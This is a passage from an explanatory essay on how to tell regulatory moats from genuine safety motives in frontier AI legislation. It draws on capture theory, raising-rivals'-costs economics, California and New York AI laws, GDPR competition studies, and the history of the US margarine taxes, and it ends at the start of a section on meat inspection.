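# Regulatory Moats and Genuine Safety Motives: How to Tell Them Apart, and Why Lasting Capture Matters

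## What a regulatory moat is, and why AI developers are accused of building one

In the autumn of 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems asked governments to regulate them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. On 30 November, he outlined a federal law to the same end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation that week. By early December no new law had followed, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

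Critics answered that the companies were asking for protection from competitors. In September, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House's AI czar until March, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they did not do it, he wrote, the public would know that their request was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). Critics on the left distrusted the companies too. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree on how fast to move may break antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called that request a ruse. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

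### The terms of the charge

Investors use the word "moat" for a durable barrier that keeps competitors away from a profitable business. A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established firms by placing a heavier burden on rivals or newcomers. An incumbent is a firm already in a market when lawmakers make the rule. In AI, the incumbents that matter most here are the frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

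Part of their competition comes from open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. A duty to monitor every user would therefore be tolerable for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but close to impossible for one that publishes its weights. Such a duty might have a good safety reason behind it and still be a moat, because whether a rule is a moat depends on how its burdens compare, regardless of why anyone wanted the rule or whether it is worth having.

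Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers a law or its regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers produced it. A bad law that legislators pass without industry influence is therefore not capture, and neither is a law that serves the public but passes because a company lobbied for it. The paper treats some industry participation as desirable because regulators need the technical knowledge that companies hold.

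This definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what "the public interest" is. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts, Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who thinks AI law exists mainly to prevent catastrophe and someone who thinks it should above all keep the market open can agree on who lobbied for a statute and still disagree about whether it amounts to capture.

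### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The suspicion that industries like being regulated is much older than AI. Its standard statement is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Economists had mostly explained regulation as a remedy for market failures. Stigler treated it as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do for itself: pay it subsidies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products, or enforce a common price. Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", which *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes as the seminal conclusion.

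His reason is that a few firms share the gains from such a rule, while its costs are spread across many customers. Suppose a rule makes a hundred million customers pay one dollar more a year, and five firms share the proceeds. Each firm gains 20 million dollars a year, enough to hire many lobbyists. No customer will spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save a dollar, and most will never learn that it exists. Dickinson, a law professor who argues against writing new statutes for each new technology, applies this reasoning to the technology industry and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

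Stigler also offered evidence, and one of his cases looks like a safety law. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, ostensibly to protect roads and the people on them. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railroads carried freight over long distances, for which trucks were then poor competition. Limits were also looser where roads were better, as a public-interest account would predict. The pattern is consistent with farmers pushing for looser limits and railroads for tighter ones, but it is a correlation across a few dozen states, and engineering concerns plainly played a part.

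The theory fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the losers are too scattered to organise. The losers from a barrier around frontier AI would include startups that nobody has founded yet, which cannot lobby, but also venture capital firms, large companies that publish open-weight models, and businesses that build on those models, all of which can. Sacks, who advises the president, has argued their case. A frontier developer that wants a moat therefore has to defeat other organised interests, which is much harder than gaining at the expense of an inattentive public.

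Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, worked out what happens when the other side counts for something. His *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) starts from a regulator who wants political support and sets a price $p$. Support $S$ rises with the industry's profit $\pi$, because firms reward their friends, and falls as the price rises, because customers have votes. Profit itself depends on the price. The regulator gains support by raising the price until

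$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi}\,\pi'(p) = 0.$$

The left-hand term, which represents customers' anger, is negative, so the other term must be positive. This means $\pi'(p)$ is positive, and profit would still grow if the price rose slightly. A monopolist free to choose would raise the price until $\pi'(p)$ reached zero. The regulator stops earlier, because raising the price further would lose more support from customers than it would gain from the industry, so the industry gets some of the profit it could make but rarely all of it.

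The model also applies to AI bills if price is replaced with strictness or barriers to entry. It then implies that a law incumbents have successfully shaped will normally contain provisions they dislike, because those are the concessions to the other side. Whether a sponsor dislikes a particular clause or profits from it is therefore only weak evidence about the sponsor's sincerity.

Stigler and Peltzman said little about people who support a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal regulatory agencies, added these people to the account in a short 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He used the example of laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, whose churches preached against drink, campaigned openly for these laws. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same laws because they shut down legal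 competitors one day a week. The two groups did not need to meet or even like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money and a steady interest in keeping it. Yandle argued that a rule with both kinds of backer passes more easily and lasts longer than a rule with only one. The details of the rule also matter, because a bootlegger benefits from a ban on Sunday sales but would be hurt by a ban on Sunday drinking.

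The investor Marc Andreessen brought the Baptists and bootleggers into the AI debate in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, casting the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Andreessen had his own interest in the matter, since his venture capital firm backs AI startups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusations of capture that serve the accuser, and cite him among their examples. The accusation may still be true, but the accuser's motives deserve the same scrutiny as the developer's.

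Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, but at a frontier AI developer one person can play both roles, which makes the present dispute unusually hard to settle. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and that his calls for regulation have long drawn the charge of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everybody to slow down. He could have both safety and commercial motives, and may not know how much each influences him.

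### Heavier rules for rivals, or weaker rules for everyone

In most arguments about AI, "regulatory capture" means, as it did for Stigler, that incumbents ask for strict rules, such as licences, that keep others out. An industry can also use its influence to weaken the rules for all its members. Wei and colleagues found that this worried the experts they interviewed more. In January and February 2024, they interviewed congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, but approached nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties shifted from model developers to the businesses that use the models, and industry self-regulation.

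These interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders expected, but weaker evidence of what companies did. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the interviews took place more than two years before frontier developers asked for a binding slowdown. Most interviewees did not think capture had yet happened in American AI policy.

The distinction matters because the remedy for each form of influence makes the other worse. Regulators can exempt small firms, scale the duties to size, or drop the rule if incumbents are using it to raise rivals' costs, but if the industry is weakening the rule, the remedy is to close the exemptions and tighten the duties. Recommendations in the literature differ accordingly. Dickinson, worried about entrenched incumbents, recommends relying mostly on general law, such as liability for harm. Wei and colleagues, whose interviewees mostly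 worried about weak regulation, recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research and policy work, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements.

Compute thresholds show how easily a regulatory moat and a genuine safety motive can be confused. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Raising the threshold means fewer models fall under the law, and an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to do this to the European Union's AI Act. Lowering it extends the law to smaller companies that can less easily afford to comply. According to *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, Sacks accuses Anthropic of lobbying Congress for a threshold about a hundred times below what current frontier models use, but the piece offers no evidence beyond his word.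 A critic concerned only about moats would welcome a high threshold, while one who fears toothless law would see it as regulatory capture.

Both kinds of critic appeared in 2026. Sacks complained of rules that only giant companies could afford, while Congressman Greg Casar, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, found Amodei's outline too soft and demanded a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A company can hardly satisfy both critics by supporting stricter rules or by supporting looser ones.

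### Motive, effect and what the institution becomes

People in this dispute often conflate three questions that need different evidence: what the sponsor of a rule wants, how the rule affects the firms it covers, and what the institution that administers it becomes over several decades.

Sacks infers motive from conduct, arguing that a company that truly feared its models would slow down without asking for anything in return. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions but argues that his proposals would still give Anthropic a cartel. Because that argument is about the proposals' effect, Amodei's sincerity doesn't rebut it. Karpf is also willing to grant that the concern is genuine, and asks who should have the power to set the pace and whether the industry should police itself.

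Settling the question of motive would take evidence like a founder's private diary. Working out what an audit costs a company of ten people requires the text of the rule and the firms' accounts instead. Whether capture lasts depends on things like who appoints the regulator, who pays its staff, where they work afterwards, and whether the people able to repair a corrupted regulator would lose by doing so.

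The history of the first federal regulatory commission in the United States shows that the people who push for a regulation can be different from those who later benefit from it. Farmers and merchants who felt cheated by the railroads pressed Congress for the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the commission. The act required reasonable rates and forbade secret rebates to favoured shippers. This restricted the railroads, but it also helped some of them, since they had used secret rebates to undercut one another. Five years later Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition, predicting that its members would increasingly take the railroads' side as it got older. In 1935 Congress, with the railroads' support, gave the commission power over trucking, their new rival. A new trucking company then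 needed the commission's certificate to enter the business, and established carriers could oppose its application. Congress loosened these rules in 1980.

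## How a safety rule can protect the firms it binds

The trucking certificates of 1935 kept newcomers out directly. Most safety rules leave the market open but make operating in it more expensive. Incumbents pay too, which makes the protection harder to see, because a company can point to its own compliance costs as evidence that it gains nothing from the rule it supports. Those costs are weak evidence, for a reason that comes from antitrust economics.

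### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a large firm to hurt its competitors. The first is predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until they give up. This is expensive, because the large firm sells the most units and so loses the most money, and the reward comes later, if at all. The second is to raise competitors' costs. A competitor with higher costs soon cuts its output, so the large firm can immediately raise its price or take market share, even if the competitor survives. The paper lists product standards and other government regulations among the ways to do this, and notes that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. It adds that a firm can often make these cost increases irreversible, which makes the strategy more credible. Statutes suit this strategy well because they are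 hard to repeal.

A firm can gain even from a cost it pays itself. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American mining case, in which an industry-wide contract raised wages at every firm. The dominant firms relied heavily on machinery and the small ones on labour, so the increase raised the small firms' costs more.

Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which each produce until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. Suppose a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by $\Delta AC$ and the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by $\Delta MC$. The fringe then supplies less. If the dominant firm keeps its own output unchanged, the price rises by $\Delta p$, and the rule is profitable for that firm when

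$$\Delta p = \Delta MC \cdot \frac{s}{s+d} > \Delta AC.$$

Here $s$ is how much more the fringe supplies when the price rises by one dollar, and $d$ is how much less customers buy.

Suppose a rule adds one dollar to the dominant firm's cost per unit and four dollars to the fringe's. If $s$ and $d$ are equal, the price rises by two dollars and the dominant firm earns an extra dollar on every unit, after paying for compliance. If customers are four times as responsive as the fringe, the price rises by only 80 cents and the dominant firm loses 20 cents a unit. An expensive rule therefore benefits the dominant firm only when customers cannot easily do without the product. In AI, this depends partly on whether customers can switch to models the rule does not cover, such as foreign ones.

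Salop and Scheffman judge the result by adding up the gains of customers and firms. A rule that raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive lowers that total. The total leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the product, but a law against catastrophic AI accidents is largely meant to protect those people.

### Fixed compliance costs

The model above concerns the cost of each extra unit. Many duties in AI laws, such as writing a safety plan, testing a model and employing people who know the law, cost a company roughly the same however many customers it serves. Such a fixed cost gives a small firm already in the market no reason to raise its price, but it protects incumbents by leading small firms to leave or never enter. In *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak observe that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs, and they analyze fixed ones.

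Suppose complying with a law costs every AI developer 10 million dollars a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in 20 billion dollars, but 20% for one that takes in 50 million, which could easily be all its profit. The sign of this kind of moat is a clause that gives every developer the same duties, whatever its size.

Small firms may also pay more for the same work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives an example from Californian privacy law. State economists expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768, assuming the company's own staff did the work. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire specialists, and at a market rate of $148 an hour the same assessment would cost $17,760.

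The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes two thresholds in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

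With such an exemption, the company with 50 million dollars of revenue avoids the 10-million-dollar cost, while a company just above the line pays 2% of its revenue. If a developer approaching the line keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it needs 50 million dollars of additional sales to earn back the 10 million it would pay after crossing. Its owners might prefer to stop growing for a while or sell to a larger company that already pays for compliance, and a sale would strengthen the incumbents. Legislators can reduce this problem by phasing duties in as companies grow, for instance by requiring a published safety plan at one size and an outside audit at a larger one.

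SB 53 already does some of this. The law firm ZwillGen notes that every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, even if its revenue is below the 500-million-dollar threshold. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. These duties are lighter than an audit, but the exemption is narrower than people who quote the revenue figure tend to suggest.

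Like fixed compliance costs, fixed maximum penalties weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a maximum of one million dollars per violation in California, and three million for repeat violations under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. One million dollars is 0.005% of revenue for the largest company in the example and 2% for the smallest. The largest could treat that as a minor expense. A maximum set as a share of revenue would put similar pressure on both.

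### Where to draw the line

The effect of a size threshold can also change over time without anyone amending it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It reports that the most common criticism was that the threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. The drafters responded by adding a second condition, that the computing for a covered model had to cost at least $100 million.

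A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also expect companies to keep their models just under any compute threshold, and regulators to respond by investigating how companies train them, which would raise everyone's compliance costs.

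Their alternative is to regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year, such as one billion dollars. A threshold this high would leave startups alone and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. It would also cover a laboratory that has raised billions but has nothing to sell, which a revenue threshold would miss. But like any threshold based on money, it assumes that dangerous models are expensive to make. A developer who found a cheap way to build one would be exempt.

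In the same paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies in the United States that make frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. The 10 million dollars in compliance costs from the example is 2% of a 500-million-dollar development budget and 1% of a billion-dollar one. A company that can pay for development can also pay for compliance, so the need for capital is a much larger barrier at the frontier. This weakens the claim that the cost of complying with modest disclosure laws entrenches the leading companies. The claim is stronger for rules that also cover developers of cheaper models, and for rules that burden companies mainly through delay.

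Published estimates suggest that reporting duties alone cost far less than 10 million dollars. Rinehart examined a rule, proposed by the Commerce Department under President Biden, that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government quarterly. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total and the rule to cover at most 15 companies. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about 33,500 dollars a year at the lawyers' wage used in the Californian estimates. Industry groups told the department that the total was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at 570,000 to 815,500 dollars per company per year.

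Rinehart also asked three language models to play compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ran from 280 to 1,140 hours. Those answers are guesses, and the officials' figure may not be much better. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's auditors found that one federal paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million. None of the figures for the Commerce rule covers an independent audit, and they describe a proposal rather than the laws that California and New York have since passed. Still, even the highest is less than a tenth of the cost in the example. A critic who says a disclosure law will shut out competitors needs to show that it costs far more than this or harms competitors in some other way.

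### Licences, copied standards and scarce auditors

A licensing requirement makes it illegal to sell a product until an authority approves it, so the delay is often its largest burden. For example, a startup that spends 10 million dollars a month and waits six months for approval of its first model will spend 60 million dollars before it can sell anything. An established developer in the same queue still earns money from its previous model. If the law exempts models already on the market, it also doesn't have to wait for approval of those.

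An exemption for existing products suggests that a licence is there to limit competition. So do clauses that let competitors object to an application, as established truckers could, or let the authority refuse a newcomer because the market has enough suppliers. A licence meant only for safety needs none of these. The law can allow refusal only on safety grounds, apply the same test to old and new models, and set a deadline for the decision. It can also require registration instead of approval, as New York's RAISE Act does, but registration cannot stop a dangerous release. If a single release could do irreversible harm, requiring approval in advance may be worth its effect on competition, provided the authority has enough staff to meet its deadlines.

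The idea has come up repeatedly. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In spring 2026 the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before their release, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The arrangement that followed in June was voluntary, so no company could use it to keep a competitor out.

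A standard protects a particular firm when legislators copy it from that firm's practice, because the firm already has the staff, software and documents it needs to comply, while its competitors have to change theirs. CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found that the bills closest to industry practice had become law, while more demanding ones had failed. Anthropic had written one of the nine as a recommendation for legislators, so these frameworks are a natural place to look for a copied standard.

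The state laws somewhat resemble Anthropic's proposal, since both require developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them and publish a safety framework. But every other framework in the comparison also required measures to protect a model from theft or unauthorised access, so the laws went further than Anthropic's proposal. Requiring developers to publish their own safety frameworks also leaves them considerable freedom over their methods. A law that prescribed one company's tests, or its scale for rating dangerous models, would be much better evidence of a moat.

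Dickinson warns that early legislation can lock in early designs. This can happen even when no company planned to benefit. The remedy is to specify what a developer has to demonstrate and accept any method that demonstrates it. But officials need more expertise to judge several methods than to check one, and a company can exploit vague wording in a flexible standard to do less.

Mandatory audits can restrict entry if there are too few auditors. Suppose a government approves five auditing firms, each able to examine four frontier models a year. If the incumbents reserve 16 of the 20 places through long contracts, six newcomers have to compete for the remaining four, and two will wait until the following year. The shortage raises prices for the incumbents too, but they can afford it. The criteria for becoming an auditor therefore matter. If candidates need several years' experience with frontier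 models, most will have acquired it by working for the incumbents. A law could instead admit anyone who passes a demanding public examination, reserve some audit places for first-time applicants, and provide public auditors for developers who cannot find a private one. The supply of auditors already matters in practice, because Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory.

### Preemption, liability shields and agreed limits

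Preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same matter, can help small companies. Each additional state law adds a fixed compliance cost, which is harder to bear for a startup with no legal department. State requirements can also differ. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states might measure training compute differently, so the same model could fall under one state's law and outside another's. But *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that New York amended its act in March 2026 and brought it largely into line with California's. Conflict between state laws is therefore a weaker argument for preemption than it was when New York passed the original act.

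The danger is a federal law that overrides many state rules and replaces few of them. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 proposed light national rules that would override existing and future state AI laws. If Congress required only a published safety plan and barred states from legislating on AI models, every developer would escape the audits and other duties that states might have imposed. That would be the other kind of industry influence, which weakens the rules for everyone. Such a law could also preserve a moat if the federal rule suited the incumbents and no state could try a different one.

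A narrow preemption clause overrides state duties only on subjects that the federal law regulates. Alternatively, the federal law can set a minimum to which states may add, but then rules again differ from state to state, which burdens small companies.

A liability shield, which limits lawsuits against companies that comply with a safety rule, can make an exemption for small firms a disadvantage to them. If a law makes developers who pass an official audit immune from certain claims and exempts small developers from the audit, the small developers save the fee but remain open to lawsuits. Investors and large customers may then prefer an audited company, since one lost case is less likely to bankrupt it. A sign of this advantage is a clause that treats compliance as proof that the company took reasonable care. A law can remove the advantage by letting exempt developers qualify for the same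 protection through a cheaper audit. It can also let courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, so that large developers still have a reason to do more than the minimum.

Agreed limits on output or pace protect the companies that are ahead when the agreement begins. Salop and Scheffman show that when newcomers cannot enter, even a cost increase that falls equally on every firm can raise the industry's profits. This can happen if the increase adds more to marginal cost than to average cost and customers have few alternatives. A shared limit on production could have a similar effect, because the companies would sell less at a higher price and nobody could undercut them. A shared limit on research could also spare companies the expense of keeping up with one another. Antitrust law therefore bears on the proposals to slow frontier AI.

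An agreement that limits how fast companies can increase their training compute protects the leader more than one that sets the same ceiling for everyone. Suppose each company may at most double its compute every year, and the leader starts with 100 units and a challenger with 10. If both double every year, after three years they have 800 and 80, and the leader still has ten times as much. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling of 200 units, the leader has to stop after one doubling and the challenger can catch up. A ceiling is even less of a moat if a public body sets it and it expires unless that body renews it. But a ceiling also lets more companies reach the level that worried people in the first place, so it has to be low enough to be safe for all of them to reach.

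### Open-weight developers

Size thresholds do little to help developers of open-weight models if the law requires control after release. Even a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, which can afford any audit, cannot switch off a copy of its model on a stranger's computer. Such a requirement protects companies that keep their model weights private from competition by companies that release them, and both groups include large companies.

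The clauses to look for are duties to monitor all use, to recall a model, or to shut down its derivatives (modified versions made by other people). SB 1047 originally included a duty to shut down models and their derivatives, which CSIS describes as one of the most controversial parts of the bill. The final text limited this duty to copies the developer controlled. CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

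Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control removes most of the disadvantage. The law can then rely more on testing before release, including tests of what happens when somebody retrains the model to remove its safeguards. It can also impose duties on the companies that host and run the copies. These changes do not help if the danger comes from release itself. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, releasing it would make that help available to everyone, and nobody could take it back. A government that believed a model could do this might reasonably forbid its publication while allowing a closed competitor to sell monitored access. The ban would protect the closed developer from competition, and no redesign could remove that effect without also removing the safety benefit.

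### What European data protection law did to competition

Economists have studied these effects in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and applies to companies anywhere that target people in the EU. Critics had warned that large technology companies would comply more easily than small ones.

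Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, drawn from the EU, the United States, Canada and a global ranking. They used a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which outside vendors each site exchanged data with. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors. Websites were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

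By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but those for advertising had not. Websites had cut their advertising vendors by 24% in the first week and still used 6% fewer at the end of the year. Concentration among those vendors had risen by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues have more confidence in the one-week results than in the later ones, because websites had been adding vendors for years and there is no clean group of unaffected websites to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have brought vendors back because they no longer expected punishment.

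Concentration rose largely through customers' choices, as websites decided which vendors to keep. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. A bank choosing an AI supplier after a new safety law might likewise pick the company whose compliance its lawyers are least likely to question. Exempting small developers would not prevent this, and might make it worse by leaving them without an official certificate to show the bank. A subsidised voluntary audit would help them more.

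The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The study also found that websites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues conjecture that this was because a violation in a small market exposed them to a fine based on their entire revenue. Revenue-based fines treat companies of different sizes more equally, but they may also lead some companies to avoid markets where they earn little.

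Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss may have mattered little. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers cannot reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

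Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and overlooked a large clean-up by Google, which began removing outdated apps from its store in 2018. Apple's store, to which the GDPR also applied, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the quarters after the law took effect, roughly continuing an earlier decline. This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps, and that figure is not a reliable estimate of the law's effect.

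The finding about new apps is more reliable. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's store had also halved by late 2018, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In both stores the decline began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers preparing for the law, but something else could have affected both stores, and they had difficulty finding apps not covered by the law for comparison. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law discouraged some developers, though its share of the total decline remains uncertain.

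Current frontier AI laws cover fewer companies than the GDPR, which applied to one-person app developers as well as to Google. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two studies are therefore a reason to worry about a broad AI law without a size threshold. They are less relevant to a law that covers a handful of large companies, except where customers start to prefer the biggest supplier.

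### One audit law in two versions

Imagine a law that requires every AI model above a certain capability level to pass an independent audit before release. The auditors look for the same dangers in every model and apply the same pass mark. The law covers two developers, one with revenue of $20 billion and the other with $50 million. An audit costs $10 million.

In the first version, each developer pays for its own audit. Auditors need three years' experience with frontier models, may choose their clients, and must write their reports in a format the larger developer already uses. The larger developer pays 0.05% of its revenue for the audit and already has its documents ready and a long-standing contract with an auditor. The smaller developer pays 20% of its revenue, has to reorganise its records, and then waits for an auditor to become free. If it spends $5 million a month and waits nine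 months, the delay costs $45 million, more than four times the price of the audit.

In the second version, a regulator pays for both audits and recovers the 20 million dollars from the developers in proportion to revenue. Each pays about 0.1% of its revenue, or 19.95 million dollars for the larger company and 50,000 for the smaller. Anyone who passes a demanding examination in the same tests may become an auditor, and a report may take any format that contains the required evidence. If no private auditor is available within 60 days, the regulator's own staff carry out the audit, and no model goes on sale without passing.

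If the examination keeps out incompetent auditors, both versions catch the same dangerous models, but only the first is a moat. The larger developer has a commercial reason to prefer the first version, since the second nearly doubles its bill. If its executives say they oppose the second version on safety grounds, legislators can ask them which danger that version's auditors would miss.

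## Five safety laws that incumbents helped to shape

Legislators usually consider a single safety bill, rather than choosing between two finished versions as in that example. The danger it addresses may or may not be serious, and companies have usually worked out already which clauses suit them. Four American laws and one international treaty, made between 1886 and 2009, show how much the results can vary.

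### Margarine: a health scare and a real fraud

Margarine reached the United States in the early 1870s, a few years after a French chemist invented it. It sold well to working-class families because it was much cheaper than butter. Dairy farmers campaigned for laws against it, relying heavily on health claims. The dairy industry called margarine "a compound of diseased hogs and dead dogs", according to American Heritage's *Time Machine*. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) found little evidence that manufactured foods of the period caused widespread poisoning.

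But the fraud was real. Grocers sold butter from bulk containers, so a dishonest one could easily pass off yellow margarine as butter. Studies from the period also found butter diluted with margarine. Customers who paid the butter price for either lost money, even if eating it did them no harm.

The Oleomargarine Act of 1886 required labels and tax stamps and let the government seize margarine that was harmful to health. It also taxed domestic margarine at two cents a pound and imports at 15 cents. Manufacturers paid $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. Senator Miller, who brought the bill forward, said he wanted to control manufacture rather than raise revenue, so that shops would sell margarine as margarine. The Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1948) quotes his speech and concludes that the tax was mainly meant to regulate competition with butter.

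In *How the fight against "bogus butter" changed the world*, the National Milk Producers Federation, a dairy lobby, still defends the act as an answer to deceptive labelling. That justifies the labels but not the size of the tax, because honestly labelled margarine was taxed at the same two cents a pound as any other. The licence fee also hit small shops hardest. A grocer who sold 1,000 pounds of margarine a year paid 4.8 cents a pound for the licence, more than twice the tax, while one who sold 20,000 pounds paid about a quarter of a cent a pound.

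Many states went further and regulated the colour. By 1898, 26 of them restricted yellow margarine, and Vermont, New Hampshire and South Dakota had passed laws requiring margarine to be pink, according to Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*. In 1902 Congress set a tax of ten cents a pound on margarine with added yellow colouring. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota’s Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* reports that in 1916 a pound of good margarine cost 26 cents in Minneapolis and St. Paul, and a pound of good butter cost 40 cents. At those prices, a ten-cent tax would have taken up most of the 14-cent difference.

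In 1886 the federal government had no food agency to enforce a labelling rule, which partly excuses taxing margarine instead. But a nominal tax would have given officials the same power to inspect and seize it. By 1948 the Senate committee thought existing food law adequately protected consumers from adulterated margarine. It proposed to repeal the taxes and require restaurants to tell customers when they served yellow margarine. Congress repealed the taxes in 1950. By the U.S. House of Representatives' count, it had been returning to the subject for nearly 65 years. Wisconsin kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967.

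### Meat: who paid the inspectors

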